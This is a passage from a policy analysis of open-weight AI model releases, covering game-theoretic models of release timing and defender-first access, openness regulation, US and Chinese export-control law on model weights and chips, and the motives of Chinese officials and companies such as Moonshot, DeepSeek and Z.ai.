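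The calculation is simpler when the adversary is a state that already has an adequate substitute, because its capability is the same whether or not the laboratory publishes. The yearly net benefit of release is then the benefit of wider access, plus the harm that better-equipped defenders prevent, minus the additional opportunistic misuse. Release with safeguards is better if this net benefit exceeds ρ times the irreversibility cost, a threshold of 0.133 when that cost is 0.38.

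One state's release can therefore change another state's best response. After Moonshot published Kimi K3, the United States could no longer keep that level of capability from China by withholding a similar model, and the remaining arguments for withholding had to concern criminals, accidents or commercial advantage. Likewise, an American release would weaken any case in Beijing for withholding a comparable Chinese model.

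How far this applies depends on what counts as adequate. Commey points out that an AI model may be a good substitute for finding software flaws but a poor one for carrying out an intrusion. A state may also have the weights without enough chips to use them widely. The formal model fits foreign releases poorly because it treats the waiting times of adversaries and defenders as independent, whereas K3's weights became available to everyone on the same day. Commey acknowledges that the formal model leaves out such common shocks, but they would be the main events in a contest of releases between states.

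### Four policies compared

Commey also compares four policies using a fuller version, in which harm rises more than proportionally as adversaries pull ahead. Under *controlled access*, the model stays on the developer's servers. Under a *defender-first window*, the developer gives selected defenders an early copy and publishes the weights later. Under the other two policies, the developer publishes the weights immediately, either with *safeguards* such as trained refusals or with *minimal restrictions*. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but these still deter some casual attackers.

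In the main example, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the highest welfare score, at −1.067. Safeguarded open weights score −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the search excluded windows longer than two years.

Commey varied thirteen settings together to see how much the best policy depends on them, and recorded the best policy at 2,048 points. Safeguarded open weights came first at 43.6 per cent of the points, the defender-first window at 31.3 per cent, controlled access at 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights at 6.8 per cent. These percentages describe how much of a chosen region each policy covers and would change with the region, so they are not probabilities.

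Controlled access was best at 7.7 per cent of the points when the settings had narrower ranges, and at 32.3 per cent when they had wider ones. Safeguarded weights were best at more points than any other option in all three versions, but in the widest version their share was 33.4 per cent, barely more than that of controlled access. Minimally restricted weights were best at 0.5 per cent of the points in the narrow version and 10.6 per cent in the wide one.

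Some settings also matter more than others. For each setting, the table shows how often controlled access was best when that setting was in the lowest or highest quarter of its range and the other twelve varied freely.

| Setting | Lowest quarter | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunistic attackers | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Benefits of wider access | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Possible large losses under controlled access | 25.8% | 12.7% |
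| Speed of adversaries' substitution relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |

The speed of substitution affects the result less than opportunistic misuse or the benefits of access do, although arguments about whether withholding is futile usually focus on it. Showing that a rival state would soon have an equivalent model therefore answers only part of the question.

A developer may also rank the policies differently from the planner. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Publishing the weights can also suit a company that wants to lower the price of a competitor's product, even though other people are harmed by misuse. A company's decision to release a model is therefore weak evidence that the release was good for its home state.

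### Releasing to defenders first

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the defender-first window as a game between a leader and two followers. The leader is a laboratory, which announces when a defender and an adversary will each get its new model. These two followers then compete over software flaws. The laboratory can give the model to both at once, give it to the defender first, or withhold it from both.

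In each week-long round, a side attempts one step. The adversary has to find a flaw and turn it into a working attack, or wait for the defender's repair and work backwards from it. The defender has to find the flaw, then write, test and ship a repair. Users then take about nine weeks to install it. Better models raise the chance of completing most of these steps.

The defender has more tasks to complete than the adversary, which explains the main result. When both sides use Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, the paper's success rates imply that the adversary needs about 7 weeks on average to produce an attack from scratch and the defender needs about 10 to ship a repair. If only the defender has Mythos Preview and the adversary uses the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.6, the adversary needs nearly 12 weeks and the defender usually finishes first. When both sides moved from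 GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's welfare hardly changed.

For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, Landolt and colleagues calculate that the laboratory should give defenders 24 rounds, or about 168 days, of exclusive access, which cuts the frequency of attacks from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic ran such a programme, Project Glasswing, and Mozilla used its early access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

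When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates at random, early access for defenders was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of draws, depending on the pair of models. The rates are estimates by a language model, GPT-5.1, which played five security experts and read benchmark results. The draws test how sensitive the result is to these estimates, but they cannot show that the estimates are accurate. The time users take to install repairs comes from industry data, but Landolt and colleagues chose the cost of delaying a release, which affects the length of the best early-access window.

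The adversary in this model has to use the laboratory's previous model until the window closes. A foreign release would break that assumption. In the main example of Commey's model, a one-year window gives a selected defender about a 70 per cent chance of being protected before adversaries find a substitute. If foreign releases cut the adversaries' average wait to three months, the chance falls to 38 per cent, and a longer window would hardly raise it. A state whose companies publish strong weights therefore makes it harder, intentionally or not, for a rival state to give its own defenders a head start.

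Competition between laboratories also shortens the window. Landolt and colleagues leave it to future work, but *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preliminary paper, models two AI companies racing to release first. Quality improves with time, and the first to release gets more than half of the market. In Qi's illustrative formulas, with a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a company without competitors would wait 2.4 years and release at about nine tenths of the highest possible quality. With two companies, if the first to release gets 60 per cent of the market, both release after about 0.7 years, at roughly half the highest possible quality. Qi does not distinguish open weights from hosted access, so the result applies to early release in general.

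### When a government makes staying closed expensive

A government can also change what its own companies gain from openness. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, exempts some open-source models from documentation duties. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025) study a regulator that sets a minimum level of openness, θ, between 0 and 1 (unrelated to Commey's θ), and a penalty *p* for developers that fall short. The developer of a general model chooses how open to make it. A specialist company then adapts the model to a particular use, and the two share the revenue.

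Opening the model means giving up some revenue and paying for documentation and safety work. In return, the developer gains reputation and no longer has to run the model for everyone who uses it. Qiu and colleagues find that it stays closed when

*p* < θ[(δ − ε − *c*)α₁ + α₀]

where δ is the developer's share of revenue from a closed model, ε its gain in reputation from openness and *c* the cost of running the model, all per unit of performance. The model's performance is α₀ before the specialist's work and α₁ after it. The right-hand side is what the developer would lose by opening as far as the threshold, and it usually grows with performance. The better the model, the larger the penalty needed to get it opened. If both the threshold and the penalty are too high, the developer withdraws the model altogether.

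For weak models, a rule can leave everyone better off. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a performance of 0.1 stays closed without regulation, and the developer and the specialist each earn about 0.048. If the developer opened the model to 0.6 under the same revenue-sharing deal, it would earn about 0.023. With a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.05, the two companies agree on a deal much more favourable to the developer, which then opens the model. The specialist raises the model's performance to 0.27, and the developer earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

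The example also shows that the condition can overstate the penalty needed. With these numbers the formula gives a minimum penalty of 0.195, but 0.05 was enough. The formula assumes that the specialist would improve a closed model as much as an open one, but here it could hardly improve the closed model at all. The condition is a better guide for strong models, because the specialist can add relatively little to them.

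This affects whether a policy of releasing can last, because a government that wants its companies to keep publishing as their models approach the frontier will have to offer or threaten more with each generation. But Qiu and colleagues include no competing developer, and competition can change the answer. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), an established developer chooses its price and openness before a competitor arrives, and what its customers learn from an open model can make the competitor's model cheaper to adopt. Qiu and colleagues summarise that paper as finding that intermediate openness can lead specialists to hold back their early work, which leaves developers, specialists and consumers worse off than with a closed model.

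### The missing game between two governments

None of these four models includes one government that decides on releases and another that responds with export controls. Mladenovic and colleagues allow countries as players, but a country can only open or close a model. Commey discusses American chip controls and Chinese releases as outside conditions that would change the substitution rates. Landolt and colleagues include no government, and Qiu and colleagues include only one.

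*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, models the United States and China as players in a game. In the simplest version, each country can cooperate or sabotage the other's progress. Growth would be highest if both cooperated, but each country does better by choosing sabotage, regardless of what the other chooses. Later versions add repeated play, preemptive strikes and shared dangers such as misuse. The choices still concern cooperation and attack, and do not include publishing an AI model.

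*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) comes closer to a model of release. It has a leading country and a follower, which advances through its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the gap each month by learning from the leader. A leader that published its models would presumably raise that fraction, and one that restricted chip exports would slow the follower's own research, but the model doesn't let the leader choose to do either. The leader also learns nothing from the follower in the model, so a release by the follower would not help the leader, although Mladenovic and colleagues expect the team behind to be the one that publishes.

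## What export-control law can reach before and after publication

An export control on a model's weights can only work before the developer posts the files. Afterwards, a government can at most punish the developer. American officials faced the same problem with encryption software in the 1990s and eventually changed the rules.

### Encryption software in the 1990s

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, US law treated strong encryption software as a munition, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote and gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a program that let anyone with an ordinary computer encrypt email. Copies spread over the internet and soon reached other countries. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation in 1993, and prosecutors closed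 it in January 1996 without charging Zimmermann. By then people all over the world were using PGP, and convicting him would not have removed their copies.

The rules also depended on the medium. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that the book *Applied Cryptography*, which prints the source code of several encryption programs, was outside its control, though a disk holding the same code needed a licence. PGP's supporters used this difference to export their program legally. They printed it as a set of books, shipped the books abroad, and had volunteers in Europe scan the pages to rebuild the software.

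The main court case was *Bernstein v. United States*. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him to get a licence first. A federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained it. An appeals court agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, mainly because officials could refuse a licence almost at will and the courts had no real power to review their decisions. The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow and that much software expresses nothing.

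The court withdrew that ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case before more judges, and the government changed the regulations before any rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it left open whether the export rules were valid. American courts have never settled whether the government may require a licence to publish code. A publisher of model weights would have a harder case to win than Bernstein did, because the judges in his case relied on programmers reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, and nobody can read a trillion weights that way.

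The regulations of January 2000 let anyone post encryption source code online without a review, provided they emailed the web address to the Commerce Department. In 2021 the department dropped the email requirement for most published encryption. PGP was only one reason for the 2000 change. The controls were also costing American companies sales, because foreign buyers were shopping elsewhere. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

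PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on any personal computer, so anyone with a copy could use it in full. A sound cipher also stays secure for decades. Kimi K3, by contrast, needs at least one very expensive machine, and better models will overtake it. The PGP precedent supports the claim that publication defeats a control on files, but it is little help in predicting how useful a published model will be a year later.

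### The American exclusion for published technology

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces, contain the American controls on goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2026), a law-review article, finds that the statute behind the regulations, the Export Control Reform Act, authorizes controls on commercial AI, and treats the open-source nature of AI software as a complication.

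Under section 734.7 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), unclassified technology or software counts as "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination, and published material is outside the regulations. Posting files on a public website is enough, and the developer doesn't need approval first. An American company might therefore need a licence to send its weights privately to a customer in a particular country, but no longer need one after posting the same files publicly on Hugging Face.

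The wording excludes some releases that people call open. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them and accepted limits on their use. That was not unrestricted dissemination, although someone leaked the files within about a week. K3 very probably does count as published. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement, but that restricts only one kind of commercial use and does not stop anyone from passing the files on.

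The exclusion also covers only what someone has published. If an American company trains K3 further on its own data and doesn't publish the new weights, the EAR apply to them.

BIS wrote the exclusion and can make exceptions to it. Since 2020, for example, files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver have remained controlled even when they are on the open internet. BIS could try to do the same for the weights of powerful models. American developers would then need permission to publish, and they could revive Bernstein's argument in court. Such an exception would have no practical effect on a Chinese company that posts its files from Beijing.

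### The diffusion rule and its moving line

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, or the diffusion rule, which contained the first American export control specifically on model weights. 赛迪智库's *人工智能扩散框架* (2025), a translation that a Chinese government research institute prepared for officials in Beijing, gives the control's classification number as 4E091 and notes that it applied to certain advanced closed-weight models. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations of training compute.

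According to Caixin Global (2025), the control also covered weights that foreign companies in any country had trained on chips of American origin. So a Chinese developer could have come under American law for sending unpublished weights to a customer in a third country. Published weights were exempt because BIS judged that, for the time being, their economic and social benefits outweighed the threat.

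BIS added an exemption for any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Suppose three American companies have closed models that score 60, 80 and 100 on some capability scale, all above the compute threshold, and the best open-weight model scores 50. The companies need a licence to export any of them. If a company in another country then releases an open-weight model that scores 85, only the closed model that scores 100 still needs a licence. The exemption would continue to cover closed models below 85 even if that company never released another model.

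For a releasing state, the exemption was as close as American law has come to a guaranteed response. A sufficiently strong release would have lifted American controls on American models without any new decision in Washington. But the releasing state would have gained little, because an American developer that no longer needed a licence could still refuse to send its weights to anyone. The exemption rested on the same reasoning about substitutes that Commey formalised.

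The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect, so the line never moved in practice. When Moonshot published K3 fourteen months later, the United States had no general control on model weights. The US government can still restrict a closed model through the company that hosts it. In June 2026 it stopped Anthropic from offering its Mythos and Fable 5 models to people who were not US nationals. Fortune (2026) pointed out that such an order cannot reach users of downloaded models.

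### China's Announcement No. 48

The more immediate legal question for a Chinese developer is what its own government allows it to export. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), and its science ministry issued Announcement No. 48, which proposes to add 40 technologies to the national catalogue of controlled exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern medicine and solar power. According to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2023), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans all exports of prohibited technologies and requires a licence to export restricted ones.

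The AI entries in China's proposed export controls cover large models, agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), computing clusters and information processing. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* lists core language-model technologies and AI chip design among them. The proposal would prohibit exports of systems for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws.

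Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published the numerical tests for large models. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* that the draft would cover a model with more than 10²⁶ operations of training compute, more than 2 trillion parameters, or a capability in the global top ten. The draft would also restrict any model, whatever its size, trained on data that China's data laws class as "important". It would ban the export of large models trained on "core" data, a higher class that bears on national security.

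Until the ministries adopt a final catalogue, exporters do not need a licence under the new entries, but they must register before exporting anything on the draft list. This requirement took effect on the day of the announcement and also covers exports already under way. It applies to transfers of ownership, licences that let people abroad use Chinese technology, and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice.

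An open release fits this system awkwardly. On the registration form, the exporter states who will receive the technology, in which country, for what use and at what price. A developer that posts weights on Hugging Face has no particular recipient or country to name, and it charges nothing. But the accompanying licence gives people abroad permission to use Chinese technology, which is one of the listed cases.

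The commerce ministry explained how it would treat different kinds of export in a briefing the same day, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The test is whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that lets foreigners use a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface would not need an export licence, because the weights stay in China. Small versions that run on a user's own device would also be exempt. Installing a restricted model on computers abroad would require a licence, though a Chinese company using its own cloud there could get one automatically.

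These rules therefore depend on who holds the technology. A foreign bank could send a million questions a day to a restricted model in a Beijing data centre without anyone filing a form. If the developer installed the same model in the bank's own building, that would be an export. For a company, hosting a model involves less paperwork than publishing it.

The ministry also promised easier treatment for exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body China has promoted, when those exports help members build their AI capabilities. A developer can favour those countries with private transfers and technical help, but a public download is available to everyone on the same terms.

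Technology already made public through open release or academic papers would stay outside the Chinese catalogue, much as published technology stays outside the EAR. An American developer can remove its weights from export control by posting them, but under the Chinese draft, posting restricted weights for the first time is itself an export that needs a licence, and the exclusion applies only afterwards.

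### Whether a model like Kimi K3 would need a licence

The draft does not cover K3. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, more than eleven weeks before the announcement. If Moonshot had still not published K3 when a final catalogue took effect, whether the catalogue covered it would depend on the three tests.

| Test in the draft | Threshold | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
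| Training compute | 10²⁶ operations | Probably below |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion |
| Capability | Global top ten | Third on the Vals Index, August 2026 |

The size test is the simplest. 科技日报's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026), an article from China's official science newspaper, called K3 the world's largest open model. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it third on the Vals Index, a ranking of language models, behind two versions of Claude. Other rankings might put it lower, so the effect of a capability test depends on which ranking the ministries choose.

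A rough estimate of K3's training compute assumes about six operations per active weight for each token of text. K3 activates 104 billion weights per token, so each token takes about 624 billion operations, and reaching 10²⁶ would take about 160 trillion tokens. Moonshot trained the earlier K2 on 15.5 trillion. Ten times as much text would leave K3 just short of the threshold, although later stages of training add to the total. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be very large and very capable and still fall below a compute threshold, which may be why the draft includes other tests.

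K3 would far exceed at least one threshold, and exceeding one appears to be enough. A first release of such a model would therefore need a licence once the catalogue was in force.

The ministry told Xinhua that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", so companies could in most cases export as soon as they filed. Under China's ordinary procedure for restricted technology, the ministries have up to 30 working days to examine an application, and up to 15 more for a further check after the parties sign a contract. Chinese trade law already has an automatic licence for goods, which officials must grant to anyone who applies properly and which exists so that the ministry can monitor trade. If the draft uses the term in the same sense, the Chinese system would be close to the one the United States adopted for encryption in 2000, in which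 the publisher informed the government and went ahead.

Automatic licences are available only for restricted technology, not prohibited technology, and strong models may fall near the border between the two. A general model that can exploit most of the software flaws in a test, as K3.1 Pro did, can also write malicious code. General models will still qualify for automatic licences if the ministries apply the ban on "malicious code generation" only to purpose-built systems, but applying it to any model with the ability could block almost every release near the frontier. The ministry's assurance that the vast majority of AI technology will remain freely exportable supports the narrow reading, but developers with models near the border would have the most reason to ask before publishing.

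Even if officials granted every licence, the requirement would change what a foreign government could conclude from a release. Before October 2026 it could only infer from Beijing's silence that Beijing had no objection. Under the new system the ministry would know beforehand about each release above the thresholds and would have allowed it, so the release would be good evidence that the state permitted it, but not that the state planned it.

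It would also be easier for Beijing to end open releases. If it withdrew automatic licensing for them, every company that obeyed the law would have to stop publishing models above the thresholds until it had individual approval. In her Straits Times opinion column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke reads the draft as Beijing making clear that it can cut off the supply of open models, though it is not doing so now.

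### The first registrations and the unfinished catalogue

Six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that two leading Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed the registration formalities and gone ahead with open release and overseas licensing. 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) carried the post. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) described the registration as state approval, a stronger claim than the post made. Announcement No. 48 gives no grounds on which the ministry could refuse a registration, so the two cases show that the filing system works quickly but reveal little about what officials would turn down.

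The state-linked account is the main source for the registrations, and neither company immediately replied when Reuters asked about them. According to *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026), a Chinese financial news report from 财联社, MiniMax's filing covered both open publication and licensing abroad, for some models it had recently released and some it had not yet released. A developer can therefore apparently clear some models before releasing them. A start-up founder told the same reporter that smaller companies had previously held back from foreign business because they had to guess where the legal limits were. The registration system may make publishing easier for them.

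Releases continued after the announcement. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported on 22 October that GLM-5.3, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, was available to download. Moonshot had released the weights of K3.1 Pro by 5 November, and they should exceed the size threshold, as K3's do. Unlike K3's weights, these were not already public, so on a plain reading Moonshot had to register before posting them.

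Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. As of 5 December the ministries had not issued a final catalogue, and the interim registration duty remained in force. Two earlier revisions each took between six and twelve months. Akin Gump's *The Ministry of Commerce published a draft amendment* (2022) dates the first draft to 30 December 2022, and the final text that CSET translated is from 21 December 2023. The second revision ran from 2 January to 15 July 2025, according to Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. If the present revision takes a similar time, the final catalogue will appear between April and October 2027, and the thresholds could change before then.

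### Chips after publication

Chips are the main thing a government can still control after publication. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says American limits on chip exports to China have helped keep OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, but that Chinese companies are finding ways around the limits. For example, ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, cites a June report that large Chinese companies were increasingly buying NVIDIA's export-controlled B300 directly instead of through intermediaries.

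Chinese companies could also rent computing power abroad. American rules apply when a chip crosses a border, and a Chinese company that rents computing time in a Malaysian data centre imports no chips. BIS had warned in May 2025 that providers could need a licence if they knew a customer was training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but ordinary commercial training remained possible.

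A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of this gap. Advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). This lets BIS reach a Chinese developer's remote training run in a third country without regulating the resulting model.

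Such a rule can slow later releases even though it cannot undo one already made. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips. When a developer publishes once a year instead of every six months, the average age of its newest free model rises from three months to six, and closed competitors have longer to sell something better. This is one reason a rival in the worked game might sensibly keep its chip controls after a release.

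The new rule does less to stop people abroad from using a model that is already public. If Moonshot rents a large cluster in Malaysia to serve K3 to customers there, the data centre is supplying computing power to a Chinese company. A Malaysian company that downloads K3 and runs it on the same chips for its own customers is not supplying computing power to a Chinese company, at least as Morrison Foerster describe the rule. Publication therefore gives Moonshot a way to reach foreign users on hardware it may no longer be able to rent. Most of the income goes to the host, though Moonshot may charge large hosts under the K3 licence.

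## Chinese policy papers and company conduct as evidence of intent

The Chinese government can stop a company from publishing a model's weights, by law or by informal pressure, but so far it has let the releases continue. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concludes that officials did not regard the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. The state therefore tolerated those releases, but calling them a state strategy would also require showing that officials wanted them for their effects abroad and that companies published partly because officials wanted them to.

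### Openness and control in official documents

The main policy document is the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called the "AI+" plan, in which China's cabinet set out to bring AI into almost every industry by 2035. The cabinet also promised to support open-source communities where developers pool models, tools and datasets, according to GMT8 Press' *Support the construction of open-source communities for artificial intelligence* (2025). It promised rewards for contributors and encouraged universities to give students credit for contributing. Local governments have added targets. Shanghai, for example, wants to incubate more than 200 good open-source projects by 2027, according to China Daily's *Shanghai unveils action plan to boost establishment of open source system* (2025).

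These measures make sharing easier and more respectable, but they don't require anyone to publish a frontier model. The cabinet also asked for control in the same plan, which calls for security assessments, filing systems and a flexible, tiered approach to governing AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* (2025).

Xi Jinping gave the same pairing of openness and control much more prominence in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*). The first of his four recommendations was openness, including open source. The second was to keep AI secure and under human control, with laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Near the end, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

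Specialists who read the speech line by line were more cautious than some newspapers, which reported it as an endorsement of open models. Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, found that the sentence on open source nearly repeats one from a Chinese governance initiative of 2023, and would have expected a stronger endorsement if the leadership were fully set on open releases. Xi closed with an old saying that the wise adapt to changes, which Sheehan took as a hint that the policy could change if the technology did.

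The Chinese slogan in the speech, 开源开放 ("open source and openness"), is also broad. Webster traces it to the 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. Osaji (2026), in *China Is Running a Different AI Race*, therefore goes too far in citing the plan as early support for sharing weights. According to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, the state news agency Xinhua applied the slogan to open chip designs in March. The government could stop companies from publishing their best weights, go on sharing datasets, chip designs and smaller models, and still claim to be following the slogan.

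In a statement, the chair of the conference's high-level meeting called open source an important path to inclusive development and asked governments to respect companies' own choices on matters such as intellectual property. The Strategist infers that a company may close its models if it would otherwise go bankrupt.

Speeches and plans like these cannot show why officials allowed a particular release. An order to publish, funding conditional on publishing, or minutes of a discussion about K3 held before 27 July would be much better evidence. A company repeating the slogan afterwards also proves little, because, as Sheehan points out, people throughout the Chinese system cite Xi's words to advance their own aims, from regulatory fights to grant applications.

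### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has also built an institution around its offer of AI to poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025 (Geopolitechs, 2025), and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan among the reported founders and notes that no major Western democracy joined. In a speech the next day, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, regional centres for applying AI, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

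The Jamestown Foundation compares the new organisation to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created before Washington had offered developing countries an alternative. Unlike the bank, which offered loans, the new organisation mainly offers access to models that China has already released.

But a bank can refuse to lend to non-members, whereas any country can download K3 without joining the organisation. Open weights may advertise the organisation, but they give nobody a reason to join. To attract members, China has to offer things it can withhold, such as training places, technical help, computing power or early access to new models. If Beijing mainly wanted to build a bloc, it would do better to give the strongest models only to members.

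Analysts disagree about how much the organisation will matter. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, sees it as a bid to bring developing countries onto Chinese technology, but wants a broader range of countries to sign before calling it a success. Alvin Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks China intends the organisation to set standards and create dependence before the United Nations agrees on anything binding, although its programme closely matches what the United Nations has proposed for the same countries.

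### Scholars who describe a strategy

Some Chinese legal scholars are much more explicit than the official documents. In a June 2026 journal article, which Jamestown quotes at length, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei describe strong open-weight models as a "digital public good". They argue that countries that adopt the models will naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules", and the article presents it as more persuasive than promoting the rules alone.

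Zhang and Xu also make a legal argument for release. They write that uploading weights to a site like Hugging Face counts as publication under American law, so American regulators find it hard to block the spread of Chinese models. This is a fair reading of the exclusion for published technology, though the exclusion covers only the files.

The claim about standards is weaker, because weights alone impose few standards. A ministry that downloads K3 can retrain it to give different answers and run it on NVIDIA chips with tools written by American and international projects. It would adopt many more Chinese standards by renting Chinese cloud services, training its engineers on Chinese software and buying Huawei hardware. Lawfare makes a similar point in comparing open weights to the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies once sold in Africa. The cheap product attracts the customer,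 and the dependence comes from the other products and services the customer needs to use with it.

Zhang and Xu's article is also no evidence that the advantages they describe led Chinese companies to release open weights, because the practice already existed when they wrote. DeepSeek, then a little-known Chinese company, had become famous worldwide by publishing its R1 model about seventeen months earlier. Officials may still have adopted the article's argument later as a reason for letting the practice continue.

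Another argument concerns China's own security. Gu Lingyun of Peking University has called open weights "digital infrastructure carrying implications for sovereignty". A ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can train the model on secret data and need not fear that the developer, even a Chinese one, will cut off the service. This gives Beijing a good reason to want Chinese institutions to have the weights, but developers could supply the weights privately without releasing them to the rest of the world.

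### The companies' own reasons

Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Li Zixuan, one of its product directors, told the newsletter ChinaTalk in November 2025 that the success of DeepSeek's R1 changed the minds of Z.ai's leaders. They saw that a company could become famous by publishing a model and still earn money from hosting it and from partnerships. Li's second reason, which applies especially to Chinese companies, was that American customers hesitate to send their data to a service run from China. As Li put it, "people just don't accept your API" (the connection through which a customer's software uses a hosted model).

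Li's audience included possible customers, and Li had an interest in making the company sound open. But Li's account is specific and commercial, and it fits the argument about second suppliers, in which a seller gives up control because customers would not buy otherwise. It also explains why a Chinese company might publish its model when an American company with an equally good one would not.

Chinese companies also release model weights to recruit staff and build their reputations. Webster notes that other start-ups saw from DeepSeek's fame how a release could attract investment and talent. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that contributing to open source earns a company respect.

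A shortage of chips is a more disputed reason for publishing weights. According to Jamestown, Liang told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power. A company short of chips struggles to serve its users and train its next model at the same time, and publishing the weights lets other people run the model on their own machines.

In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) reject scarce computing power as a main cause. Their paper, published by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, cites reports that Chinese cloud companies have spare capacity for running models. Alibaba, which has the most chips in China, has also published more than anyone else, while smaller and poorer start-ups often tried to charge for access first. If scarcity were the main cause, companies with fewer chips should be the ones publishing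 more.

That comparison omits ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and one of the largest companies in Chinese AI. It keeps its Doubao models closed, as the scarcity explanation would predict of a company with plenty of chips. Moonshot has far fewer chips and publishes its best model. Alibaba is an awkward test of the explanation because it has another reason to publish. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, has said that open models create demand for AI and so for the company's cloud services, whose revenue rose 34 per cent in the year to September 2025. Scarce chips may well influence Moonshot's decision to publish even if they do not explain Alibaba's.

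Companies may also release open weights to hurt the market leaders. A free model that is good enough for most work makes it harder for OpenAI or Anthropic to charge high prices, which leaves them less money for research. In March 2024, before Moonshot had released any of its Kimi models openly, its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that for a company with a leading model "open-sourcing it would very likely be irrational", but that laggards might do it to stir things up. Mladenovic and colleagues derived nearly the same result, and Moonshot later released open weights itself, as Yang had said a laggard might. Asked about this after the release of Kimi K2 in 2025, Yang cited both conviction and market tactics, and added that open weights helped to find customers, such as a start-up building a legal assistant.

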